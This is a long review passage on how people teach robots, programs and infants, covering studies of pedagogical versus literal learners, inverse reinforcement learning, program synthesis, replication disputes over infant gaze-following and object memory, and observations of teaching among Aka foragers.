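In all these experiments, the researchers chose how people had to teach. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) instead let people propose their own methods. The researchers showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by reinforcement. One was a cleaning robot that had to find patches of dirt without hitting the furniture, and the other was a robotic arm that had to push a box of medication to a target. Each person watched an early, middle and late stage of each robot's training and wrote how they would help it learn, which produced 204 responses.

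Hilpert and colleagues sorted the teaching methods in these responses into five kinds of signal:

| Signal | Example based on the responses |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Praise the robot when it turns towards the dirt |
| Correction | Slow the arm down and stop it moving sideways |
| Demonstration | Put the robot behind the box and push |
| Information | Give the robot a map of the dirt and furniture |
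| Holding back | Leave everything alone once the robot is finding the best route |

Many suggestions involved changing the robot or the task rather than sending the robot a signal. Some people wanted to add a sensor or a gripping hand, for example, while others wanted to remove some of the vases or always put the medication in the same place. Someone who can only demonstrate, or only press a reward button, can't act on any of these ideas.

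The robots in the study had already finished training, and participants could only write about how they would teach them. This makes the evidence about demonstration particularly weak, because participants could describe a demonstration but not give one. In one response that the researchers counted as a demonstration, the participant told the robot to travel to the edge of the space, move down and come back the other way, which could just as well be an instruction. People who had the robot in front of them might find it easier to move its arm than to describe the movement. The study therefore shows a range of methods that occur to people, but not how often they would use each one.

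Hilpert and colleagues deliberately left out the interaction because, they argue, people who teach a live robot adapt to its shortcomings, which hides how they would naturally teach. Vollmer and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out the interaction also loses something, since much of what their participants did was a response to the robot's gaze and mistakes. The two studies also required different things of participants. A person can decide in advance to give a robot a map, but can repeat the part it got wrong only after it makes a mistake.

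But people do not always adapt in ways that help. Vollmer and colleagues' participants slowed down for a robot whose gaze moved at random, and the dog trainers kept rewarding programs that were exploiting their rewards. People seem to respond readily to signs that a learner is paying attention or has made a mistake, but have more trouble working out how it learns. In their written responses, several people wanted to tell the cleaning robot where the dirt was or what its goal was, but the robot learned only from the rewards that followed its own moves and could not use a map.

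## What a machine should assume about its teacher

People often misjudge how a machine learns, and the machine's designers can misjudge people in turn. Designers might expect a detour made for the learner's benefit to mislead a program that takes every demonstration for an ordinary attempt at the task. Ho and colleagues found the opposite in 2016. They gave paths from the coloured-tile game to one such program, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm called Maximum-Likelihood IRL. It adjusts a numerical weight for each colour until the observed path becomes as probable as possible. The weights came closer to the true rewards after showing than after doing, whether the paths came from people or from the models. (Ho and colleagues plotted this comparison but reported no statistical test of it.)

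A doer who can reach the goal over white tiles has no reason to step on orange, so the doer's path gives little evidence of whether orange is dangerous. When a shower steps onto orange with white tiles free on either side, even a literal algorithm can reasonably infer that stepping on orange loses no points.

Ho and colleagues gave the algorithm some help by not letting it assign a positive value to any colour. Without that limit, it might have inferred from someone's looping over orange tiles that orange earns points.

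### Four pairings of person and robot

A machine could go further and assume that the person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is only doing the task, or the reverse. In their example, a person can walk on grass or pavement. If the person takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is only doing the task, gives a one-third probability that grass is acceptable. A pedagogical robot, which assumes the person is teaching, gives a probability of zero. If the person steps onto the grass, both robots conclude that grass is acceptable.

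To score these beliefs, suppose that grass is acceptable half the time and the robot must state the probability that it is. The robot loses points equal to 36 times the square of its error. The table gives the average loss.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 2 | 0 |
| Person is only doing the task | 6 | 9 |

The pedagogical robot's average loss of 9 points comes from the quarter of cases in which grass is acceptable but the person happens to take the pavement. It then assigns zero probability to grass being acceptable and loses all 36 points. The literal robot loses 16 points in those cases and 4 points whenever grass is unacceptable.

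Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in any game where the person and the robot receive the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. U(teaching, pedagogical) ≥ U(teaching, literal), because the pedagogical robot is by definition the best response to a person who is teaching.
2. U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal), because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well with it as one who ignores it.
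3. U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pedagogical), because the literal robot is the best response to a person who is only doing the task.

Steps 2 and 3 together show that a literal robot with a pedagogical human never does worse than a pedagogical robot with a literal human. The person's teaching only has to work at least as well as not teaching, but each robot must respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes.

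The theorem compares human-robot pairs with different people in them, but a designer can't choose the person. If the person is known to be teaching, the pedagogical robot is still the better choice. But the ranking implies that the literal robot has the better worst case, because both robots do worst with someone who is only doing the task, and the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogical one with that person. A designer who knows how common teaching is can compare average losses instead. In the grass example, the pedagogical robot loses less on average if more than 60% of people teach.

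### When people were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the human demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Each robot inferred the most probable of the eight reward functions from a demonstration. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogical robot was significantly less accurate with doers than the literal robot was with showers.

More surprisingly, the pedagogical robot had no advantage even when people were trying to teach. The literal robot was slightly more accurate, although the difference was not significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers that followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogical robot did better. Real teachers must therefore depart from the model in ways that hurt the pedagogical robot more than the literal one.

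Some people who were asked to teach may have only done the task. The doing model fitted better than the teaching model for 89.7% of the doing group, but the teaching model fitted better for only 70.0% of the showing group. (These percentages match 26 of 29 people and 21 of 30, although Ho and colleagues analysed 29 in each group.) With groups this small, the true share of people asked to teach who fit the teaching model better could be anywhere from about 50 to 85%.

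When Milli and Dragan simulated a showing group in which only 70% of people taught, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and doing from one step to the next. The pedagogical robot was still right 97% of the time when everyone taught on half of their steps, which was the best single value for the group. Its accuracy again fell to 90% when each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted a real one. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

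But this explains only part of the result, since a pedagogical robot with 90% accuracy would still have outperformed the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways that neither mixture captures, perhaps through carelessness. If a demonstrator forgets to visit the purple tiles, a pedagogical robot treats the omission as evidence that purple is dangerous, while a literal robot infers much less from it.

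### Better predictions and worse inferences

Giving the robot a more realistic model of people reduces its losses in the grass example. If 60% of people teach, the literal and pedagogical robots both lose 3.6 points on average. A robot whose model includes that percentage gives grass a probability of one sixth after seeing someone on the pavement, and loses 3.0 points on average.

The step-by-step mixture predicted what people who were teaching did far better than either pure model, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring the rewards from human demonstrations. Milli and Dragan describe the mixture as a way to estimate how far each person is teaching, but each result they plot applies a single value to everyone, so the results are weaker evidence against a robot that adapts to individuals.

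A model that predicts behaviour better can make a robot worse at inferring goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example that has two hidden goals, three actions and nine observations. Suppose people in a kitchen want either tea or coffee, and a robot sees one action from each of nine people.

| | Opens tea caddy | Fills kettle | Grinds beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wanted tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
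| People who wanted coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Tea, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model gives these nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³. The second gives them (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, which is a quarter as much, mainly because its probability for grinding is too low.

Now suppose the robot has to infer the goals, and starts by treating tea and coffee as equally likely. Opening the caddy or grinding beans settles the matter under either model, so only the three people who filled the kettle count. The first model gives each of them an even chance of wanting either drink, and the probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³, or 1/8. Under the second model, someone who fills the kettle wants coffee with probability 2/3. Two of the three did, so the probability of getting all three right is (1/3)(2/3)², or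 4/27. This is higher than 1/8, so the worse predictor is better at inferring goals. (The paper prints the last figure as (1/3)(2/3)³, or 8/81, which would reverse the conclusion.)

The example relies on the robot starting from even odds when twice as many people wanted coffee as tea, an error that the second model's mistake happens to offset. If the robot started from the correct odds, it would give all three correct goals a probability of 4/27 with the first model and 16/125 with the second, so the better predictor would also be better at inferring the goals. The coloured-tile experiment had no such imbalance, because the eight reward functions came up equally often.

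But the general point doesn't depend on the mismatch. A model can be badly wrong about whether coffee drinkers grind beans or open a packet and still tell that they are making coffee and not tea. A small error about the kettle can matter more. Designers should therefore test how well a model of people infers their goals, as well as how well it predicts their next step.

All of Milli and Dragan's evidence about people comes from one experiment, in which the demonstrators expected another person to learn from them. Milli and Dragan tested one family of teaching models, with parameters that Ho and colleagues had fitted to the same demonstrations. The robots learned from recordings, so the demonstrators could not notice and correct a robot's wrong guesses.

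### Machines that people taught directly

Simulated pairs can't settle what a machine should assume about a human teacher, because the simulated teacher usually behaves much as the learner expects. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, paired simulated robot arms that stacked blocks, with no person involved. Both arms practised inferring their own goals from their own movements, which taught them to move less ambiguously. This pair learned faster than a standard pair, especially from few demonstrations.

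In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had 20 students each teach two programs which tiles on a five-by-five grid were good, bad or neutral. At each step, the student saw ten arrows on random tiles and chose the most helpful one. The literal program learned only from the chosen arrow. The other program assumed that a teacher would pick the most useful arrow, so it also compared the chosen arrow with the nine the student passed over. The program that assumed a teacher learned the tiles' rewards better and collected more of them (p < 0.01).

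When a computer picked the arrows at random, that program lost its advantage and its results became much more variable, because it treated the random choices as informative. This agrees with the theorem. The program also had an easier task than Milli and Dragan's robot, because the menu gave it a complete list of the arrows the student could have chosen instead.

People who teach by example also seem to do better with a pedagogical program. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, asked 48 people to get two programs, one literal and one pedagogical, to reproduce patterns of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles. They placed symbols on a grid one at a time, and after each symbol the program displayed its best guess. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pedagogical program (95% interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% found it easier to work with.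 Many marked only the corners of the pattern for the pedagogical program, but with the literal program they also had to place pebbles around the outside to show where the pattern ended.

Pu and colleagues conclude that people naturally assume a listener who considers why they chose an example. Another explanation is that the pedagogical program simply favoured sensible patterns. With a simulated teacher, the pedagogical program needed 3.3 symbols, compared with 3.8 for a program that did not model the teacher but favoured patterns with fewer animals. Much of the benefit might therefore be available without modelling the teacher.

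*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* tested both kinds of program on the examples people had given in this study and in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study of string patterns. The table gives the share of patterns each program identified.

| Examples people gave | Literal program | Pedagogical program |
|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, taught to the literal program | 64% | 75% |
| Grid patterns, taught to the pedagogical program | 15% | 92% |
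| String patterns, taught to the literal program | 28% | 88% |
| String patterns, taught to the pedagogical program | 13% | 82% |

The second and fourth rows put the literal program at a disadvantage. People stopped giving examples once the program they were teaching had succeeded, so lessons meant for the pedagogical program were often too short for the literal one. The other two rows use lessons tailored to the literal program, so they don't have this problem, and the pedagogical program still did better.

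These people were teaching in both cases, so the replays are comparable only with Milli and Dragan's showing group, where the pedagogical robot had no advantage. The results may differ because a person types an example string only to teach, whereas a player who crosses a grid is also trying to reach the goal, and the robot can't tell which steps were meant to teach it. Feedback may also have helped, since people could see each guess and adjust, but it can't be the whole explanation because the people in the first and third rows had adjusted to the literal program.

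A machine can also learn to expect informative examples without calculating a teacher's choices each time. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, trained a neural network on informative examples chosen by a simulated teacher. Eleven people then taught a total of 340 string patterns to this network and two others, one trained on random examples and one on examples that people had written. The network trained with the simulated teacher was 22.8 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on random examples, and about as accurate as the one trained on people's examples. The simulated teacher was therefore realistic enough to be useful for this task.

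None of these programs estimated whether the person was teaching. No experiment published by the end of 2026 seems to have had people demonstrate a task to a live machine that made this estimate for each person. A test of such a machine would need a comparison group of people who were only doing the task, because a program that always assumes the person is teaching will appear to work well if everyone in the test is.

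### Assistance models

Milli and Dragan's theorem covers assistance models directly, because the person and the robot share a payoff. In these models, a wrong belief does harm only if it changes what the robot does. In the office-supplies example, a literal robot makes 90 staples for someone who barely prefers them and is only doing the task. A pedagogical robot would be more confident that the preference is strong, but it would also make 90, so its extra mistake does no harm. If it could ask a question first, its misplaced confidence might stop it from asking.

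Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build their assistant on the assumption that a person values an action both for its direct progress towards the goal and for the help it will prompt from a literal robot. That suits a short exchange in which the person expects help and the robot is set up to give it, but much of what a household robot observes will be people going about their day. An assistant that treats their actions as lessons may stop buying milk because someone in a hurry left it out of her coffee one morning.

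Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could instead make robots easier to teach, even if this means keeping them simple. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, took a similar approach by having the learner report to its teacher what it had already learned. Their teachers compared two ways of doing a task and said which was better. A learner that picks its own comparisons can rule out, on average, at most about half of the remaining possibilities with each one, because it has to choose without the answer, whereas a teacher who knows the answer can pick a comparison that rules out three quarters.

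This advantage depends on the teacher knowing what the learner still has to learn. If one family member teaches a robot where the mugs go, another who didn't see the lesson may teach it the same thing again. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, teaching by someone with perfect knowledge of the learner took about half as many rounds as letting the learner choose its own questions, but four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's lessons lost part of this advantage.

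They then had 101 people take turns with a simulated second teacher. The learner either said nothing, summarised its own beliefs, or estimated what the person believed about it and picked the statement that would best correct that. The learner's final beliefs were closest to the true rewards when it made the corrective statements. In the rounds taught by people rather than the simulated teacher, these statements also led to more improvement than silence, but not detectably more than the simple summaries, which require no model of the teacher.

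## Repeated studies and teaching outside the laboratory

A household robot would mostly learn from people who have no instructions from a researcher, but nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments. That evidence is more trustworthy if repeated studies find the same results and if people also teach without being asked. Repetition matters most for the infant studies behind natural pedagogy, the theory that babies are born able to recognise when somebody is addressing them in order to teach.

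### Following an adult's gaze

Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, showed six-month-olds films of a woman sitting between two toys. She looked down at the table, then turned towards one of the toys. For ten infants, she looked into the camera and raised her eyebrows before turning. For another ten, she kept looking down for the same two seconds while a colourful moving cartoon covered her head.

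Each infant's score was (c − i) / (c + i), where c is the number of films in which the infant's first look from the woman's head to a toy went to the toy she was looking at, and i is the number in which it went to the other toy. An infant who looked first at the right toy in four films and the wrong one in two would score 0.33, while guessing would give 0 on average. Infants followed the woman's gaze after eye contact but not detectably after the cartoon. The difference between the two conditions corresponds to a d of about 1.2 (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 2.2).

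The cartoon was a non-ostensive attention-grabber, meaning that it drew infants' eyes to the head without addressing them. Eye contact makes infants look at a face, so they are more likely to see it turn. Without the cartoon, this alone could have produced the difference. Infants looked at the head for about as long during the cartoon (1.54 seconds) as during eye contact (1.61 seconds).

In a second experiment, another 20 infants saw the cartoon while a voice said "Hello", either in the sing-song tone adults use with babies or in a flat tone. They followed the woman's gaze only after the sing-song greeting. Senju and Csibra concluded that infants of this age follow gaze when someone has addressed them.

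But infants may also become more interested in a person who has just done something, whether or not she was communicating. To test this, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, added a film in which the woman shivered with her eyes down. Their 22 six-month-olds followed her gaze about as well after she shivered as after she made eye contact, but not when she did nothing first. Szufnarowska and colleagues declared one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy false.

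In *For the record*, Csibra, Hernik and colleagues (2014) replied that Szufnarowska and colleagues had reported effect sizes more than twice as large as they should have been. With the right formula, d falls from 0.94 to about 0.46 for eye contact and from 0.89 to about 0.44 for shivering. Szufnarowska and colleagues had also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and halve the p-value. Two-tailed tests give p ≈ 0.04 for eye contact and 0.054 for shivering, so only the eye contact result is significant. Every infant also saw every kind of film, so eye contact in one could have affected responses to the next.

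These objections weaken the evidence that infants follow gaze after shivering, but they don't show that eye contact works better. The two effects were nearly the same size, and having one p-value just below 0.05 and the other just above it isn't evidence that they differ. Infants also looked at the woman's head for about the same time in both films. But with only 22 infants, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for eye contact.

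Later studies have not settled the question. A 2018 experiment by Gredebäck and colleagues avoided carry-over by assigning each of 94 six-month-olds to one kind of scene, and again found that infants followed gaze without signs of communication. *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals* (Hernik and Broesch, 2019) repeated the comparison of greetings on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu where parents interact face to face with babies less than Western parents do. The 22 infants there, aged five to seven months, followed gaze after a greeting in a baby-directed voice but not after one in an adult-directed voice. This is good evidence that the response doesn't require a Western upbringing. But the baby-directed greeting was also longer and higher-pitched, so it may just have caught their attention better.

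Csibra and colleagues objected that "attention" cannot explain gaze following unless researchers can measure the two separately. *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* proposes bodily arousal as the mechanism. The study again used films in which a woman made eye contact, shivered with her eyes closed, or gave no cue.

Byers-Heinlein, Tsui and colleagues (2020), in *The development of gaze following in monolingual and bilingual infants*, report the largest project to use the original films. They analysed 322 infants from 11 laboratories in eight countries. Gaze following improved with age and was similar in monolingual and bilingual infants. The researchers wanted to compare language backgrounds, so they showed only the films with eye contact, and the results can't show which explanation is right. A study of the same size that also included a shivering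 condition would be much more informative about natural pedagogy.

*Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review of eye gaze in infant language development, found only a few studies that directly compared gaze with other ways of attracting attention, and their results were inconsistent. Eye contact seems to help infants follow gaze, but the stronger claim that infants follow gaze only if they are addressed first is doubtful.

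### Remembering what an object looks like

Natural pedagogy also predicts that addressing infants changes what they remember. If someone is teaching them about a kind of object, what the object looks like should matter more than where that particular one is.

Yoon, Johnson and Csibra tested this in 2008 by showing nine-month-olds films of a woman with an unfamiliar object. In some films, she greeted the infant, made eye contact and pointed at the object. In others, she spoke in an adult tone without looking at the infant and tried to reach the object. Screens then hid the scene for a few seconds and opened to show the same object in the same place, the same object in a new place, or a different object. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so looking longer at a change suggests they remembered what was there before. The infants looked longer at a different object after the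 greeting and at a new location after the reach.

Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019), in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, tried twice to repeat this. In the original films, the hand was visible for 6.8 seconds when pointing but only 4.5 seconds when reaching, so they made the two last equally long. In their first attempt, infants' first looks lasted longer when the object had changed than when nothing had, whether or not the woman had addressed them. Only 6 of the 24 infants analysed showed the full original pattern. Total looking time did depend on whether the woman had addressed them, but after the reach they looked least when the object had moved, which is when the original infants had looked longest.

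Csibra then told the team that the screens in the original study had hidden the objects for three seconds, not five as the published method stated. The original study had also excluded infants who looked away at any point while the objects were hidden, a standard that no infant in the first repeat would have met. Silverstein and colleagues changed both details and tested 79 more infants, but could keep only 24. This time, infants showed no sign of remembering either kind of change. The Bayes factor was about 4, meaning the results were about four times as likely if there was no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified. They call this moderate evidence for no effect.

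The repeat studies could have missed a smaller effect, and excluding 70% of infants leaves an unusually attentive group. But the original study excluded 57%, so it has much the same weakness.

*Eye Contact Affects Object Representation in 9-Month-Old Infants* (Okumura, Kobayashi and Itakura, 2016) had earlier reproduced part of the original result. The study used a live adult instead of films and varied only where she looked.

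| Study | Infants analysed | Changes noticed after being addressed | Changes noticed otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 24 | Different object | New location |
| Okumura and colleagues | 28 | Different object | Both |
| Silverstein and colleagues, first attempt | 24 | Different object | Different object |
| Silverstein and colleagues, second attempt | 24 | Neither | Neither |

Okumura and colleagues suggest that infants who received no eye contact remembered more in their study because babies learn better from live demonstrations than from films. They also point out that reaching for an object may draw attention to its location, since a person has to know where something is to pick it up. If so, the pattern in the original experiment may have come partly from the reach rather than from the absence of communication.

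The best support for part of the original claim comes from Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding*. They preregistered their predictions, showed each infant two films of every type, and kept data from 36 of 41 infants. After eye contact, infants' first look at a different object lasted 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 seconds for an unchanged one. Without eye contact, the averages were 1.4 and 1.0 seconds. Eye contact did not detectably affect their response to a new location. On the main measure, total looking time, the overall test for an effect of eye contact narrowly missed significance (p = 0.05002).

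Thiele and colleagues then showed another 36 infants films of two adults who looked at each other and at the object, but never at the infant. The results followed the same pattern. Eye contact may therefore help infants remember what an object looks like even when it isn't directed at them. This fits better with the idea that infants learn from any shared attention to an object than that they need someone to address them.

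*Revisiting the Object-Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*, a review of two decades of research, lists another negative result. Michel, Matthes and Hoehl found that eye contact, baby talk and using the infant's name made no significant difference to how much infants aged nine to ten months later preferred a new object to one an adult had looked at. However, a single failure can also be counted twice. FORRT's *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two failed repeats of the 2008 study, but both appear to be the same project, the one by Silverstein and colleagues.

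In the repeated experiments with the squeaking toy, children explored less after a complete lesson than after an interrupted one, even though the adult had addressed them in the same way in both cases. This result doesn't depend on whether babies recognise ostensive cues from birth, so the doubts about infants don't automatically apply to older children.

### Eleven lessons an hour

Researchers who watch daily life in small communities disagree about whether adults there teach at all. Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, filmed ten Aka infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each, in or near their camps in central Africa. An adult or child counted as teaching if they changed their behaviour to help the infant acquire a skill or knowledge. Shouting "snake!" would not count, even if an infant learned from it, because the aim is to warn people.

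The 10.1 hours of film contained 112 episodes of teaching, or about 11 an hour. The average episode lasted 20 seconds, but almost half lasted less than three. People taught infants how to dig for yams, cut with a knife, hold a baby and share food, among other things. The infants imitated what they had just seen about 40% of the time after a demonstration or a lesson with ostensive cues.

The rate depends heavily on what counts. The table divides up the individual acts of teaching, of which an episode could contain several.

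| What counts as teaching | Acts in 10.1 hours | Acts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in Hewlett and Roulette's count | 169 | 16.7 |
| Praise, disapproval or moving the infant away from trouble | 52 | 5.1 |
| Drawing attention to a skill or fact with ostensive cues | 41 | 4.1 |
| Demonstrating a skill | 30 | 3.0 |
| Handing over a tool to practise with | 9 | 0.9 |
| Explaining in words | 6 | 0.6 |

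The other 31 acts were giving the infant errands and moving the infant's body, for example to show a dance step. Infants also spent 18 minutes of each hour on somebody's lap facing the rest of the camp. Hewlett and Roulette regard this as teaching too, because other higher primates don't do it and earlier researchers described it as important for learning language. They didn't include it in their count, however, and couldn't tell what infants learned from it. If it is included, Aka infants are taught for about a third of the time. If only spoken explanation counts, they are taught less than once an hour.

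This helps to explain why the anthropologist David Lancy concluded that teaching is rare in small-scale societies. Hewlett and Roulette report that he uses "teaching" to mean instruction by dedicated adults, adapted to the child's stage of development, as in Western schools. Aka infants received almost nothing like that. But Lancy also says that teaching is rare even if it means only "self-conscious demonstration", which is hard to reconcile with three demonstrations an hour. He could still be right if most of the demonstrations weren't self-conscious, but nobody can tell that from a film.

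Psychologists who study teaching as a human ability usually count an act as teaching only if it is intended to make someone else learn. Gärdenfors distinguishes five levels of intentional teaching: approving or disapproving, drawing attention, demonstrating, conveying concepts, and explaining how concepts are related. He argues that other animals reach only the first two, with one possible exception in elephants.

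Biologists often use Caro and Hauser's 1992 definition of teaching, which doesn't require intention. A knowledgeable animal must change its behaviour only when a naive one is present, gain nothing immediately from doing so, and help the other to learn sooner or better. Meerkats qualify because they give their young dead scorpions first, then live ones without a sting, and finally intact ones. It is harder to show that the Aka adults qualify, because Hewlett and Roulette didn't measure what the infants eventually learned. Michelle Kline classifies teaching by how it helps the learner, and includes both direct instruction and letting a child watch.

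The Aka rate may also be higher than usual. Hewlett and Roulette filmed mostly in the morning and late afternoon, when adults were relaxing in camp, and some adults may have performed a little for the camera. They cite research in which the rate falls to two or three episodes a day as children get older. Even in their recordings, infants spent an average of 9.4 minutes per hour practising skills and only 3.8 minutes being taught.

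*Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* also found teaching at every age, but mainly of abstract information. Children learned visible skills by watching and imitating. The Aka adults, by contrast, often taught infants to use tools that the infants could see people using every day.

Families differ in how and how much they teach. None of the Aka adults used a sing-song voice while teaching, and they relied heavily on touch and pointing. *The cultural evolution of teaching* reports that Tsimane toddlers in Bolivia hear less than a minute of talk per hour of daylight, while middle-class Western parents often teach skills, such as walking, that children would acquire anyway. Hewlett and Roulette filmed no Western families, so the teaching rate they measured doesn't show whether Aka infants are taught less than Western ones.

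These observations support the basic claim that people change their behaviour for learners, because nobody had asked the Aka adults to teach. But the researchers didn't compare an adult's demonstration of digging with the same adult digging alone, so the films can't show whether the movements were larger, slower or more informative than usual, as demonstrators' movements were in many of the experiments.

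### Conditions built into the experiments

In most of the experiments with adults, researchers told demonstrators to teach. This instruction probably makes people teach more than they otherwise would, and they can learn from its wording what to show. None of the grid games by Ho and colleagues tested people who had an audience but no instruction to teach. The closest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which people knew that an AI would learn from their choices but weren't told to teach it. They still rejected unfair offers more often, so people can teach without being told to. However, they saw regular reminders that the AI was learning, which few people would get in daily life.

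Many demonstrators also expected a bonus if the learner did well. The bonus should make people put more effort into teaching than they otherwise would, and it may lead them to concentrate on whatever the learner's test will measure. The ultimatum experiments varied who would benefit, and people taught the AI about as much when only strangers would receive its offers. This suggests that people don't need a personal reward to teach, but it doesn't show whether that holds when teaching takes serious effort. Parents in the toy studies exaggerated their demonstrations without any bonus, although they had an interest in their own child.

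Teaching in an experiment rarely takes time away from anything else. In the coloured-tile game, players could wander over safe tiles without losing points, which probably encouraged longer demonstrations. Senders in the Tacit Communication Game often made detours even though they lost points by doing so, whereas most demonstrators with only a few seconds to collect objects played for the highest score. These were different games, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of what demonstrators had to give up to teach.

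Many lessons in the Aka camps lasted only a few seconds, and Hewlett and Roulette suggest this may be partly because short lessons take little effort. People sometimes put more effort into teaching. In *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill*, Lew-Levy, Bombjaková and colleagues (2022) studied adolescents among the BaYaka, who also live by foraging in the Congo Basin. Spear hunting is difficult and dangerous, so an adult has more reason to spend time teaching it than showing an infant how to clap.

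Demonstrators in the grid games also knew that the learner had only two, three or eight possibilities to consider. This makes teaching look easier and more successful than it usually is. When Aboody and colleagues gave a simulated learner more rules to consider, the same lessons led it to the right rule far less often. Having so few possibilities may also hide some of the benefit of knowing that someone is teaching, as Ho and colleagues suggested for the jumper game.

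Finally, the learner is often a stranger, and in many of the computer tasks demonstrators never see the learner. A teacher who doesn't know what the learner already understands may have to spell out more, which would make demonstrations longer and more exaggerated. But that teacher is also more likely to explain the wrong thing, so the learner may gain less. Hewlett and Roulette suggest Aka lessons may be short partly because the adults know the infants well. Mothers gave 29 of the 41 lessons that included ostensive cues.

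The studies of exaggerated movement had parents teach their own infants, but did not test whether they would teach someone else's infant differently. Van Schaik and colleagues varied only what the adult partners seemed to know about the toys, and this made no detectable difference.
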